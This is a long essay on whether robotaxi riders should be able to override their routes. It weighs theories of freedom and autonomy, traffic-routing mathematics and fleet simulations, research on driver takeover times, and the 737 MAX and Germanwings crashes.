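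Pettit replies that on this view Anna could make herself freer by charming the operator, since that would lower the probability of interference, though surely she would only be adapting to her lack of freedom. Carter and Kramer answer this well: if Anna must be charming to keep her route, she has lost the option of taking it while being rude. Their answer doesn't cover cases like the giant's, where the risk is low whatever anyone does. But robotaxi companies don't fit that description well, because they change owners, run short of money and receive demands from governments. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years, and someone who accepts Carter and Kramer's theory could still worry about Anna.

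Pettit's own difficulty is that almost everyone would dominate everyone else if the ability to interfere were enough for domination. A few neighbours, for example, could always get together and block a driveway. He answers that power doesn't dominate people who can effectively control how others use it. A police officer who closes a street under a public law, for reasons that citizens can challenge, interferes with drivers without dominating them. Beth's operator may have the same technical powers as Anna's, but it can't use them as it pleases. A clause that allowed rerouting "for operational reasons" would not give Beth this protection.

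Rules only work if somebody notices when the operator breaks them, and a violation is hard to notice when it diverts a single car. Disconnecting prevents the operator from interfering over the network, so nobody has to watch for it. But Beth would also lose the warnings about closed roads, and she may reasonably prefer a regulator with access to the records.

Small interferences are particularly hard to police. Danaher borrows the term "micro-domination" from Tom O'Shea's work on people with disabilities who depend on others to help them wash, eat or go outside. O'Shea means the power to impose decisions that are individually "too minor to be contested in a court or a tribunal" but that together have a major effect on someone's life. Danaher thinks algorithmic tools create a similar situation and gives the choice of driving route as one example. No judge would hear a case about a two-minute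 detour past a shop, but if it happened on all 500 of the rides Anna takes in a year, she would lose nearly 17 hours.

Danaher's comparison is weaker for phone apps in general. O'Shea's cases typically involve people who rely on a care home or a few carers, whereas a phone user's maps, news and films may come from rival companies. Danaher thinks power over people's choices is more fragmented in Europe today than when the Catholic Church shaped most of those choices. The comparison works better for someone who depends on one robotaxi company for every trip. It may also fit people who work for an app. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) apply the republican theory to ride-hailing and food delivery, and argue that some algorithms help create new relationships of domination.

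Danaher's main illustration is Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She kept the pregnancy off social media and avoided paying by card for anything related to it, which made her behaviour look potentially criminal. Danaher takes this as a visible case of domination. However, it is one person's experience, and it is better evidence that opting out can be difficult than that anyone was giving her orders.

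### Choosing not to choose

The rider may have been glad to lose the choice. Cass Sunstein, in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), argues that people often have good reasons to let others decide: they are busy, they lack information, or they don't enjoy the decision. Forcing them to choose anyway is paternalistic, because it overrules their decision not to choose. Requiring the rider to approve every turn, for example, would not show her more respect.

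This is a strong defence of delegation, but a weaker one when the delegation can't be reversed. Danaher reports that Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend nudges, small changes in how options appear that steer people towards one of them, by arguing that people can still notice and reject them. A driverless car with no route controls fails that test, although a navigation app passes it. Software updates can also change what the car does, so a rider may end up delegating something different from what they were originally happy to delegate.

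Sometimes, however, people want an option taken away. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Dworkin uses the story to show that losing liberty can express autonomy, since Ulysses had decided on reflection which of his desires should prevail. Danaher did something similar when he used one program to block other, more distracting ones while he wrote his chapter.

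A gambler might instruct his car never to take him to the casino. An override would defeat the purpose, because he would use it when he was tempted to gamble. A law that gave every user a permanent override over every decision would therefore prevent some people from binding themselves in this way.

Whether an irrevocable delegation is still an exercise of autonomy depends on what it covers and how long it lasts. Ulysses foresaw a particular danger, set his own terms and expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed. The gambler's case is harder because he may need to collect a sick friend from the casino, or decide after five years that he can be trusted to eat there. A car can't reliably distinguish a relapse from a genuine change of mind, but letting him cancel the instruction with two days' notice would protect him from sudden temptation without binding him to a decision he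 made years ago.

Giving up control permanently is different from giving it up for a time. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. Signing away all control over one's movements might be an autonomous act, but it would be odd to call the next forty years an exercise of autonomy. Accepting a robotaxi company's terms is much less drastic. But a passenger who taps "agree" has usually not thought about rerouting, and the company wrote the terms, so her agreement is not much like Ulysses's decision to have himself tied to the mast.

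### Responsible without an alternative

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) seems to show that unused options can be irrelevant. In Frankfurt's best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

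In a similar case, a man tells his driverless car to drive slowly past his former wife's house to frighten her. He doesn't know that a hacker with the same aim would have sent the car there if the man had entered any other route. The man could not have avoided her street once the car set off, but he is still to blame for what he did.

Some philosophers object that a small alternative always remains, since the man could at least have entered a different route and forced the hacker to act. Even if Frankfurt is right, his cases are about responsibility. They suggest that the lack of an override doesn't excuse a rider who wanted the harmful route. They give no reason to blame a passenger who entered an address and never thought about the streets, because she didn't decide on the route the way Jones decided on his action.

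Nor do they show that Jones is free in the political sense. John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with someone whose company he enjoys, and stays willingly. If the police had locked the door without good reason, they would have wronged him even if he never tried the handle. Black resembles Pettit's kind master because he never interferes but would allow Jones only one course of action. So a person can be responsible for an action even while dominated.

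### Three conditions and one trip

Danaher uses Raz's conditions to ask whether an algorithmic tool undermines people's rationality, their range of options (which he calls optionality), or their independence. A tool that undermines all three clearly undermines autonomy. If the answers are mixed, someone has to judge how serious each effect is.

A single ride probably won't harm her rationality. Danaher largely discounts this risk because digital assistants are useful only to people who already have plans, though he allows that relying on these tools for a long time might weaken people's mental abilities.

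She gains the option of travelling without knowing the way, but she may lose her say over the streets. Danaher notes that even a map app can leave its user with one "live" option by highlighting a preferred route. The effect on her autonomy depends largely on how the car determines what she wants, and Danaher uses a classification by Gal to separate the cases. If she tells the car which streets to take, it follows her stated preferences. If it shows her three routes, she picks from a menu. If it uses her past trips to predict that she likes the river, it acts on a prediction. Danaher thinks that following stated preferences obviously supports autonomy and that acting on predictions supports it much less.

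Researchers disagree about how much a navigator's bad guess matters. According to Fossa, Rubel and colleagues think such mistakes are small restrictions within an overall expansion of what people can do, and don't affect significant parts of a person's life. Fossa doubts this because people can have personal reasons for avoiding a road. Both could be right about different trips. A route that gets a driver to her sister's ten minutes late restricts her only slightly, but one that takes her past the house of someone who once attacked her is a more serious restriction.

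Her independence is most at risk. Danaher describes insurers who offer better deals to drivers who accept monitoring. Once most people have accepted, refusing may become so expensive that the offer works like a threat. Something similar could happen with fares if the operator charged more to riders who chose their own route. Danaher also discusses "hypernudging", Karen Yeung's term for personalised steering that continually adapts to users, mostly without their noticing. The car might learn that the woman agrees to a paid coffee stop when she is tired, and start suggesting one only on those evenings.

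An override would let the passenger choose some streets again, but it wouldn't change the fare and would do little about the timing of the coffee offer. Danaher also warns against comparing new technology with an imaginary past in which nobody interfered with anyone. Human taxi drivers sometimes take the long way round too, and a passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell.

The following table sets out what a robotaxi rider would need under each theory.

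| Theory | What the rider needs | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all options | Override | Disconnecting and exit also raise the count if they open up further options |
| Counting only options that differ | Override | Only where the routes differ in ways a reasonable rider could care about |
| Adequate range (Raz) | Exit | She needs another way to travel; an override matters if her range would otherwise be too narrow |
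| Non-domination (Pettit) | Way to disconnect | Enforceable limits on the operator can take its place |
| Probability of interference (Carter and Kramer) | Exit | A way to disconnect becomes important if diversions or reprisals are likely |
| Delegation (Sunstein) | Exit | She may give up even this for a limited time and purpose, if she sets the terms |
| Frankfurt's cases | None of the three | They concern responsibility, not political freedom |
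| Rationality, optionality and independence | Override for a poor range of routes; way to disconnect for outside control | Neither protects her from unfair prices, and rules on the operator may protect her independence better |

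## What it costs others when one car leaves its assigned route

When a rider overrides her assigned route, she adds a car to the street she chooses, and the people already driving there lose a little time. Anyone who wants to allow overrides has to weigh that delay against the rider's freedom to choose.

Traffic researchers distinguish selfish routing, in which each traveller takes their own fastest route, from system-optimal routing, in which someone assigns routes to minimise travellers' total travel time. "Selfish" is a technical term that describes only how the route is chosen, so it also applies to a nurse hurrying to a night shift.

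### Two roads into town

Suppose 1,000 cars drive into town every morning, and each can take one of two roads. The ring road is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. The bridge is short and narrow, and takes 60*x* minutes when a share *x* of the cars uses it, so 6 minutes if a tenth use it and 60 if all do. The example goes back to a 1920 work by the economist Arthur Pigou.

Under selfish routing everyone takes the bridge, because it is never slower than the ring road. They all spend 60 minutes, so the town would be no worse off without a bridge. A planner who could assign the routes would look at the average instead:

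average minutes = 60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* · *x* = 45 + 60(*x* − 0.5)²

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is 0.5. Half the cars then take the ring road in 60 minutes, half cross the bridge in 30, and the average is 45. Selfish routing takes 4/3 as long. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that this ratio is the worst possible in any network where the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic. In such networks, perfect coordination can therefore save at most a quarter of the total travel time.

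The 500 people on the ring road may not be satisfied with the average, because they can see that the bridge would get them to work in half the time, and an override would let them use it.

### What one override costs

If one ring-road rider overrides her car and takes the bridge, the crossing takes 30.06 minutes and she saves 29.94 minutes. The 500 people already using the bridge lose 3.6 seconds each, or 30 minutes altogether. The total travel time of all 1,000 cars therefore rises by only 3.6 seconds.

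That total is tiny because her gain almost cancels their loss. She may still have treated them badly, but people impose delays of this size on each other all the time, for instance by pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing.

The costs grow quickly when others do the same:

| Ring-road riders who switch | Bridge (minutes) | Average (minutes) | Saved by each switcher (minutes) | Lost by each original bridge user (minutes) |
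|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | – | 0 |
| 10% | 33 | 45.15 | 27 | 3 |
| 50% | 45 | 48.75 | 15 | 15 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

If a tenth of the ring-road riders switch, the average trip is only 9 seconds longer. But an override button can still do harm, because every ring-road rider has the same reason to press it. Even after 90% of them have switched, the next one saves about 3 minutes. If they all switch, everyone is back to 60 minutes, including the people who switched first.

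An override's effect on other drivers depends on which road the driver takes instead. Someone assigned to the bridge who takes the ring road for its scenery spends an extra half hour in the car but makes the crossing slightly faster for everyone else. A woman avoiding the street where her former husband lives may add to traffic or reduce it, depending on the street. Overrides that people make to save time are the troublesome ones, because they send cars towards the same roads. An operator knows which roads are crowded, so it could treat these overrides differently without asking drivers for their reasons.

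### Steeper delays and an unhelpful short cut

On real roads, delay rises more and more steeply as traffic grows. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, use a standard engineering formula in which the added delay grows with the fourth power of traffic relative to capacity. If the bridge took 60*x*⁴ minutes, selfish routing would still put everyone on it for 60 minutes. The optimum would send 67% of the cars over the bridge in 12 minutes and the rest round the ring road, for an average of about 28 minutes, less than half the time under selfish routing. Under that plan, a ring-road rider could save 48 minutes by switching to the bridge. The first few overrides would still add little to the average, which would rise by about 12 seconds if a tenth of the ring-road riders switched.

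Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the lowest possible total has no upper limit if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic. But they also prove that selfish routing never takes more total time than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that opening a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose there are two routes into town, each with a wide stretch that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. Then the council opens a short cut, which takes no time to drive, from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern narrow stretch.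 Each driver can now use both narrow stretches, and since neither is ever slower than a wide one, they all do. The trip now takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes.

The short cut gives each driver more freedom if freedom is measured by counting options, as Pattanaik and Xu do. But it also makes each driver half an hour later for work, and closing it would make every driver better off.

Whether a deviation harms anyone also depends on how good the assigned routes are. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (Po, Yeung and Saad, 2020) simulated random networks of 100 junctions, each joined to three others, with all the cars heading for one destination. When some drivers switched from system-optimal routes, the total cost always rose and the drivers who kept to their routes were always worse off. The switchers gained only while they were a small minority. Each had chosen a new route on the assumption that everyone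 else would keep to theirs, so when many switched at once, they crowded onto the same quiet roads.

When the cars started on their shortest routes with no coordination, the total cost fell when a small share of them switched, and those that kept their routes always gained. If a robotaxi operator sends every car by its shortest route, other road users may benefit when a few riders override it.

### Tolls, turns and part of a fleet

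A toll can remove the reason to switch routes without removing the choice. Drivers will choose the system optimum by themselves if each one faces her own travel time plus the delay she causes others, a principle that Roughgarden and Tardos trace to earlier work. On the bridge, the travel time and the delay are each 60*x* minutes. At the optimum, each is 30 minutes, so the right toll is whatever half an hour is worth to a driver.

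If everyone values an hour at $20, the toll is $10, or the equivalent of 30 minutes. The toll and the 30-minute bridge crossing together are then equivalent to 60 minutes of driving, the same as the ring road or the old crossing, so drivers don't benefit until somebody spends the revenue. Sharing it equally would give each of the 1,000 drivers $5 a day.

People value time differently. A surgeon might pay the $10 every day while a cleaner at the same hospital takes the ring road. The cleaner would receive $5 under the equal refund but might still resent the arrangement. Brown and Das say that tolls work in theory and in practice, but that democratic societies have repeatedly rejected them because drivers see them as unfair or unnecessary. That is a little sweeping, because London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003.

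Better information might achieve something similar without a toll. Brown (2022), in *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing*, studies what happens if commuters learn both how long each road takes and how much longer that is than when the road is empty. In Pigou's example, a commuter who minds a minute of slowdown as much as a minute of travel would treat the bridge as if it took 120*x* minutes, as she would with the ideal toll. But this depends on people disliking congestion for its own sake, and Brown shows that in some networks any slowdown information makes traffic worse.

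Another remedy is for riders to take turns. If each rider uses the ring road on alternate days, everyone averages 45 minutes and nobody always gets the slower route. A rider would still be tempted to override on her ring-road days, because it could save her half an hour. The operator could let her skip a turn and take an extra one the following week. This suits commuters better than visitors, who make the trip once and would never take the extra turn.

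Taking turns on slower routes would also guard against a hidden unfairness. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018) describes a route planner that improves traffic even when few people use it. Its designers worry that it may assign slower routes more often to some groups, such as people on low incomes, because their model doesn't consider such characteristics.

Finally, a planner may need to control only some of the cars. Suppose one operator agrees to send 200 cars by the ring road. The other 800 cross the bridge in 48 minutes, and the average falls from 60 minutes to 50.4, 64% of the greatest possible saving. With 500 cars, the operator could achieve the full saving and leave every other driver free to choose. Its own passengers would still spend 60 minutes, the same as without coordination, but everyone else would arrive earlier, so the operator would probably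 have to offer its passengers cheaper fares.

Brown and Das propose a central system for cars that can switch between human driving, driver assistance, remote control and full automation. At each junction, the system would give control to whichever of these it predicted would make the best choice for traffic as a whole. In their simulations, this consistently reduced congestion. It reverses the usual idea of an override, because the person would get control when the system predicted that her choice would suit everyone else.

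### When one operator controls many cars

Each of Pigou's drivers is a negligible part of the traffic, but a large robotaxi fleet is not, so its operator has to consider how its own cars delay one another. If the operator ran 400 of the 1,000 cars and wanted only to minimize their average travel time, it would send 200 of them by the ring road. The bridge would then take 48 minutes, so the human drivers, all on the bridge, would have shorter trips than the fleet's average of 54 minutes.

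A selfish operator can also make things worse for human drivers. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 drivers who chose each day between a short road with little capacity and a longer road with more. Their choices depended on what they had learned from their own trips and on personal taste. After 200 days, some of the cars were handed to a single operator that knew the travel times and could predict exactly what the human drivers would do.

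While the operator had a small share of the traffic and minimised its own fleet's travel time, its cars travelled faster and human drivers travelled more slowly. It sent all its cars down the short road, taking advantage of the fact that some people preferred to avoid it. Once the fleet exceeded about a quarter of the traffic, both groups travelled faster than before, and the human drivers gained more. That threshold depends on congestion and on how much people's preferences vary.

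In the researchers' other tests, a large fleet set to minimise everyone's total travel time could reach the system optimum, but with large differences between drivers. One set to slow human drivers down could make traffic swing back and forth between the roads, delaying everybody.

*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025), the published version, added an experiment in which people could join or leave the fleet. The operators that deliberately slowed human drivers ended up with the largest fleets, presumably because people joined to escape the traffic those operators had caused. The researchers acknowledge that their model of switching is simplified and that nobody understands such decisions well. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on people's freedom to leave a fleet to discipline an operator whose cars affect people outside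 them.

More recent simulations use real street maps. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, modelled 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. They replaced 40% of the human drivers with driverless cars that learned by trial and error to shorten their own trips. The remaining human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer than before, and the driverless cars' trips became 3.7% shorter. On a 20-minute trip, a human driver would lose about 20 seconds.

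The researchers then made each driverless car's score depend partly on the delay it caused others, which they measured by rerunning the day without that car. When this delay had a weight of one tenth, the human drivers' loss fell to 1.1% and the driverless cars also did slightly better. A textbook toll would give the delay full weight. In Ingolstadt, however, raising the weight from one tenth to just one fifth lengthened both the driverless cars' trips and the overall average.

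In another version, only the tenth of the driverless cars with the most influence on traffic were routed with other road users in mind. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before the change, while trips in the driverless cars routed only for their own riders' benefit became 4.2% shorter. These effects are small and come from three runs of a simulation in which the human drivers stopped adapting once the driverless cars arrived. But riders in the first group would have the same complaint as Pigou's ring-road riders.

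Such results may not carry over to a real city. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, found that standard learning methods often failed to reach the best solution even in trivial cases, or needed very long training. They also point out that no accurate model of human route choice exists, and that training the cars on real streets could destabilise traffic. Using AI agents as stand-ins for people may not help. In the experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), both groups received an advisory that named the emptier road and added that many other drivers would probably switch to it.

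### Will people take the slower road?

Some drivers will follow advice to take a slower route for the sake of others. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies, published between 2012 and 2023, which all found that fewer drivers do so as the time they have to sacrifice increases.

The wording of route guidance also affects which route people choose. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* reports a survey that offered people routes from a real network that would take them varying amounts of extra time but reduce congestion or emissions. When the aim was to relieve congestion, openly advising people to take the socially better route worked better than just giving them the information.

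Agreeing to a detour in a survey doesn't make anyone late, so the answers may not match what travellers would do on the road. For this reason, van Essen, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Travelers' compliance with social routing advice*, combined a hypothetical choice experiment with one that recorded what travellers actually did, and also asked them about their intentions and motives.

Djavadian, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses*, tested whether people would give up all control over their route. Two of them had earlier designed a system in which connected junctions guide driverless cars through downtown Toronto. In a simulation where every car obeyed, it cut travel times by up to 40%. In the new study, 17 people each made three comparisons in a virtual-reality simulator between driving themselves, with a steering wheel and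 pedals, and riding as a passenger in a car that the system guided. On some rides they could read a virtual newspaper or play a game. After seeing both trip times, they said which trip they preferred.

Congestion, the chance to do something else, and how much control the participants felt they had over their lives all affected their choices. All 17 were students or employees at the researchers' laboratory, so we can conclude little about the public from the results. The researchers also did not ask them to accept a slower trip so that strangers could have a faster one, which is what the ring-road riders would have to do.

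Djavadian and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that drivers were much more receptive to mandatory than to voluntary guidance. Perhaps people mind a detour less when they know other drivers can't refuse one. If so, mandatory guidance might feel fairer than a voluntary system.

### Whether the benefit justifies compulsion

Governments already restrict routes for the common good, and even Fossa accepts that the common good can outweigh a rider's control. A one-way street forces some people to drive further, but hardly anyone thinks it violates their autonomy. A general objection to compulsory routing is therefore too broad, because it would also apply to one-way streets.

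However, compulsion helps only to the extent that it saves more time than voluntary measures. In the original two-road example, if half the ring-road riders refuse to cooperate, the average trip takes 48.75 minutes and the town still gets three quarters of the possible saving. If only a tenth refuse, it gets 99%. A ban on overrides could therefore save much time only if many riders would otherwise refuse and tolls or taking turns didn't work.

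Compulsory routing also affects people differently from one network to another. Closing Braess's short cut saves every driver the same half hour, so they would all have reason to support it. People on Pigou's ring road spend 60 minutes with or without coordination, so they neither lose nor gain. In other networks, some people lose. By the travel-time formula that Jamróz and colleagues use, the short road and the long road would each take about 16.4 minutes if everyone chose the quicker one. At the system optimum, the short road takes about 12 minutes and the long road nearly 19, so those sent the long way would be more than two minutes worse off than without coordination. Forcing the same people to take the long road every day without compensation would be hard to defend.

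Total travel time is a crude measure of the common good. It counts a minute the same for someone driving to the gym as for someone about to miss a medical appointment, and it leaves out the people who live beside the road. An override lets a rider act on information the planner doesn't have. That is worth keeping if it doesn't harm others too much, and an operator could limit the harm by rationing overrides. Suppose each ring-road rider could override her route twice in a month of 20 working days. If people spread these overrides evenly, a tenth of them would switch on any given day, and the average trip would take 9 seconds longer. The ration would fail if everyone saved their overrides for the same rainy day, so the operator might need a daily limit as well.

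It also matters who plans the routes, because the collective benefit can justify compulsion only if the assigned routes serve everyone. A robotaxi company that minimises its own fleet's travel time has a different aim, and the simulations suggest that this can slow down other road users. If such a company told riders that they couldn't choose their streets because of traffic, it should give them evidence. Psarou and colleagues argued in 2025 for tools to monitor and regulate how driverless cars choose their routes, and outsiders would need something similar to check the company's claim.

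Safety aside, the case for forcing cars to keep to their assigned routes is strongest where a single car can do a lot of harm. In Pigou's example, one more vehicle adds an average of a few seconds for everyone behind it. But a car that enters the only lane left open for fire engines can hold up an entire rescue, so its rider would need an extraordinary reason to justify taking that street.

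## Taking control back: overrides in cars and aircraft

"Override" can mean ticking an "avoid tolls" box or taking the steering wheel, and a good argument for letting riders do one may not justify letting them do the other.

### From a preference to a hand on the wheel

The weakest kind of override is a preference setting, where the user states a wish in advance and the software takes it into account. A little stronger is a request for something now, such as a stop at the next corner, which the machine may refuse or delay. After a stop command, the machine must end the trip and controls only how it does so. The strongest override is direct control, where a person steers and brakes and the machine cannot intervene.

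This order reflects how little the machine can thwart the user, not how much the user benefits. For example, a woman who wants to avoid the street where her violent former husband lives needs only a preference setting that the operator respects, while a stop button would just let her get out near his house.

### What a robotaxi rider can do

Waymo's riders can change their destination, cancel the trip or have the car pull over, but the software chooses the route "all on its own", according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. They can also use the screens, seat controls and windows, but Waymo's *In-car features* describes all other controls as "off-limits". Riders can also add stops during the trip, which changes the car's route, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. The woman who likes the riverside street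 could therefore override the route by adding stops along it, but this would be clumsy because the car would presumably pull in at each one.

Waymo's Jaguars still have steering wheels. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or tries to sit in the driver's seat, so the wheel in effect works as another stop button. When a car can't continue, someone may well take the wheel, but not the rider. In 2024, Waymo told customers that a roadside team would reach them within a few minutes and drive them to their destination.

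Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists several ways to end a ride early. Touching "Pull Over" on the screen requests a stop at the roadside as soon as it is safe, which may take longer on a highway. A Stop button between the ceiling lights makes the same request and connects the rider to staff. The strongest control is the door lever, which the rider can pull all the way up in imminent danger or if the car does not respond to the request. This releases the door and makes the car stop in its lane, and Tesla warns that it could kill someone. Even the lever does not fully override the software, because at high speed the car may pull over instead of stopping at once.

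Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, involves its staff more closely. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) says that a rider can press "Pull Over", but staff speak to the rider to confirm the request, and the vehicle stops only when conditions appear safe. Staff then help open the doors. Riders can open them with an emergency handle if staff tell them to get out immediately or if they can't reach anyone.

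Most of this caution is reasonable, since a car that stopped in the fast lane would endanger its rider and everyone behind her. But safety only justifies letting the car choose where to stop, not letting the car or its operator decide whether to stop. If operators had to publish a maximum wait before stopping and record a reason whenever they exceeded it, a regulator could tell whether a car that kept going had been looking for a safe place.

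Riders also have to know what they can do. One Waymo passenger said the doors opened only after she threatened to criticise the service on social media, according to InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude’: L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo*. Waymo replied that the riders had pressed "pull over" and could have left safely at any time. If Waymo is right, she could have left but didn't know it, which would have felt much the same as being locked in.

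Robotaxi passengers cannot take the wheel to escape a threat. According to Jalopnik, nearly all the tools available to threatened passengers are indirect. In 2024, Waymo advised riders who felt unsafe to call 911 and warned that the car might stay where it was until the police arrived. A driver in her own car could edge around a man standing in front of it, but she could also run him over. A button that made the car leave by any clear route, using its own sensors, would give the passenger most of what she needs without letting her hit him.

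Some riders can't use any control because they are asleep or seriously ill. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 calls about robotaxi passengers who had fallen asleep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Remote staff try to wake the passenger through the speakers, then often have to call 911. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. For the few passengers who are seriously ill, it matters more that somebody else can stop the car and open the door than that they have a control themselves.

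### Why people take over badly

Cars with partial automation let the driver take the wheel, and at Level 3 she must do so when the car signals. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then rely on those same people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, and their skills fade without practice.

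Automated systems tend to need human intervention when conditions are unusual, so an out-of-practice operator gets the most difficult work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Airlines can send pilots back to the simulator every few months, but car owners get no such retraining.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to take over by braking, steering or pressing a button after a warning or a hazard appeared. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest was for drivers given a 60-second countdown.

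Comparisons within experiments show what made drivers slower or faster:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A long time limit instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 |
| A warning by sound instead of only by sight | −1.41 |

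The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of the time limit is also easy to misread, because drivers who have longer may use the extra time to look around. Zhang and colleagues call for more research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator are in no physical danger. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a study of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. However, those were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

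Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who can take far longer. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation, which left an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first deliberate action. But drivers may ignore a warning that comes too early, because it can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. The car would probably have to monitor the driver's eyes and hands throughout the trip, which the driver might dislike more than an occasional badly timed warning.

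*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* draws on earlier experiments showing that takeover time alone doesn't establish safety, because drivers also need to understand the situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had more than four minutes to respond, but they put the aircraft into a stall and never recognised it, according to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. All 228 people on board died.

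These findings are a strong reason not to expect a passenger to grab the wheel in an emergency. They hardly apply to the choice of route, because someone who asks her car to take the bridge usually has minutes to decide, and the car still does the driving.

### The 737 MAX and Germanwings 9525

Two air disasters show how an override can fail in opposite ways. In the first, the pilots needed to overcome a machine and couldn't, while in the second the danger was a pilot's control over the aircraft.

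Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would push again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted nose-down automatic trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. Boeing hadn't described the function in the pilots' manual.

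On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

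The crew did have a working override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The day before, different pilots had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, used those switches and landed safely. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit to help them think.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the pilots did use the switches. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, but couldn't because the aircraft was flying too fast. The motor's power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it was a cause but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew, who it believed could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

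The American board had already found in 2019 that Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Whatever the crews did wrong, the safety of Boeing's design depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly to a function that nobody had told them about.

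Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. When the captain stepped out of the cockpit, the co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The door, which was reinforced to stop hijackers, kept the captain from getting back in. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately while suffering from a mental disorder that he had hidden from his employer.

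The obvious remedies conflict. Giving pilots final authority over the computer might have saved the passengers on the MAX, but the Germanwings co-pilot had that authority and used it to fly into a mountain. Giving the computer final authority might have prevented that crash, but the pilots of the MAX were struggling against a computer's commands.

Investigators and regulators mostly sought remedies other than overrides. Changes to the MAX made MCAS less dangerous when it was wrong. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show that the nose is too high, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. After Germanwings, the BEA tried to keep unfit pilots away from the controls by recommending closer medical follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and support for pilots who can't work for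 medical reasons.

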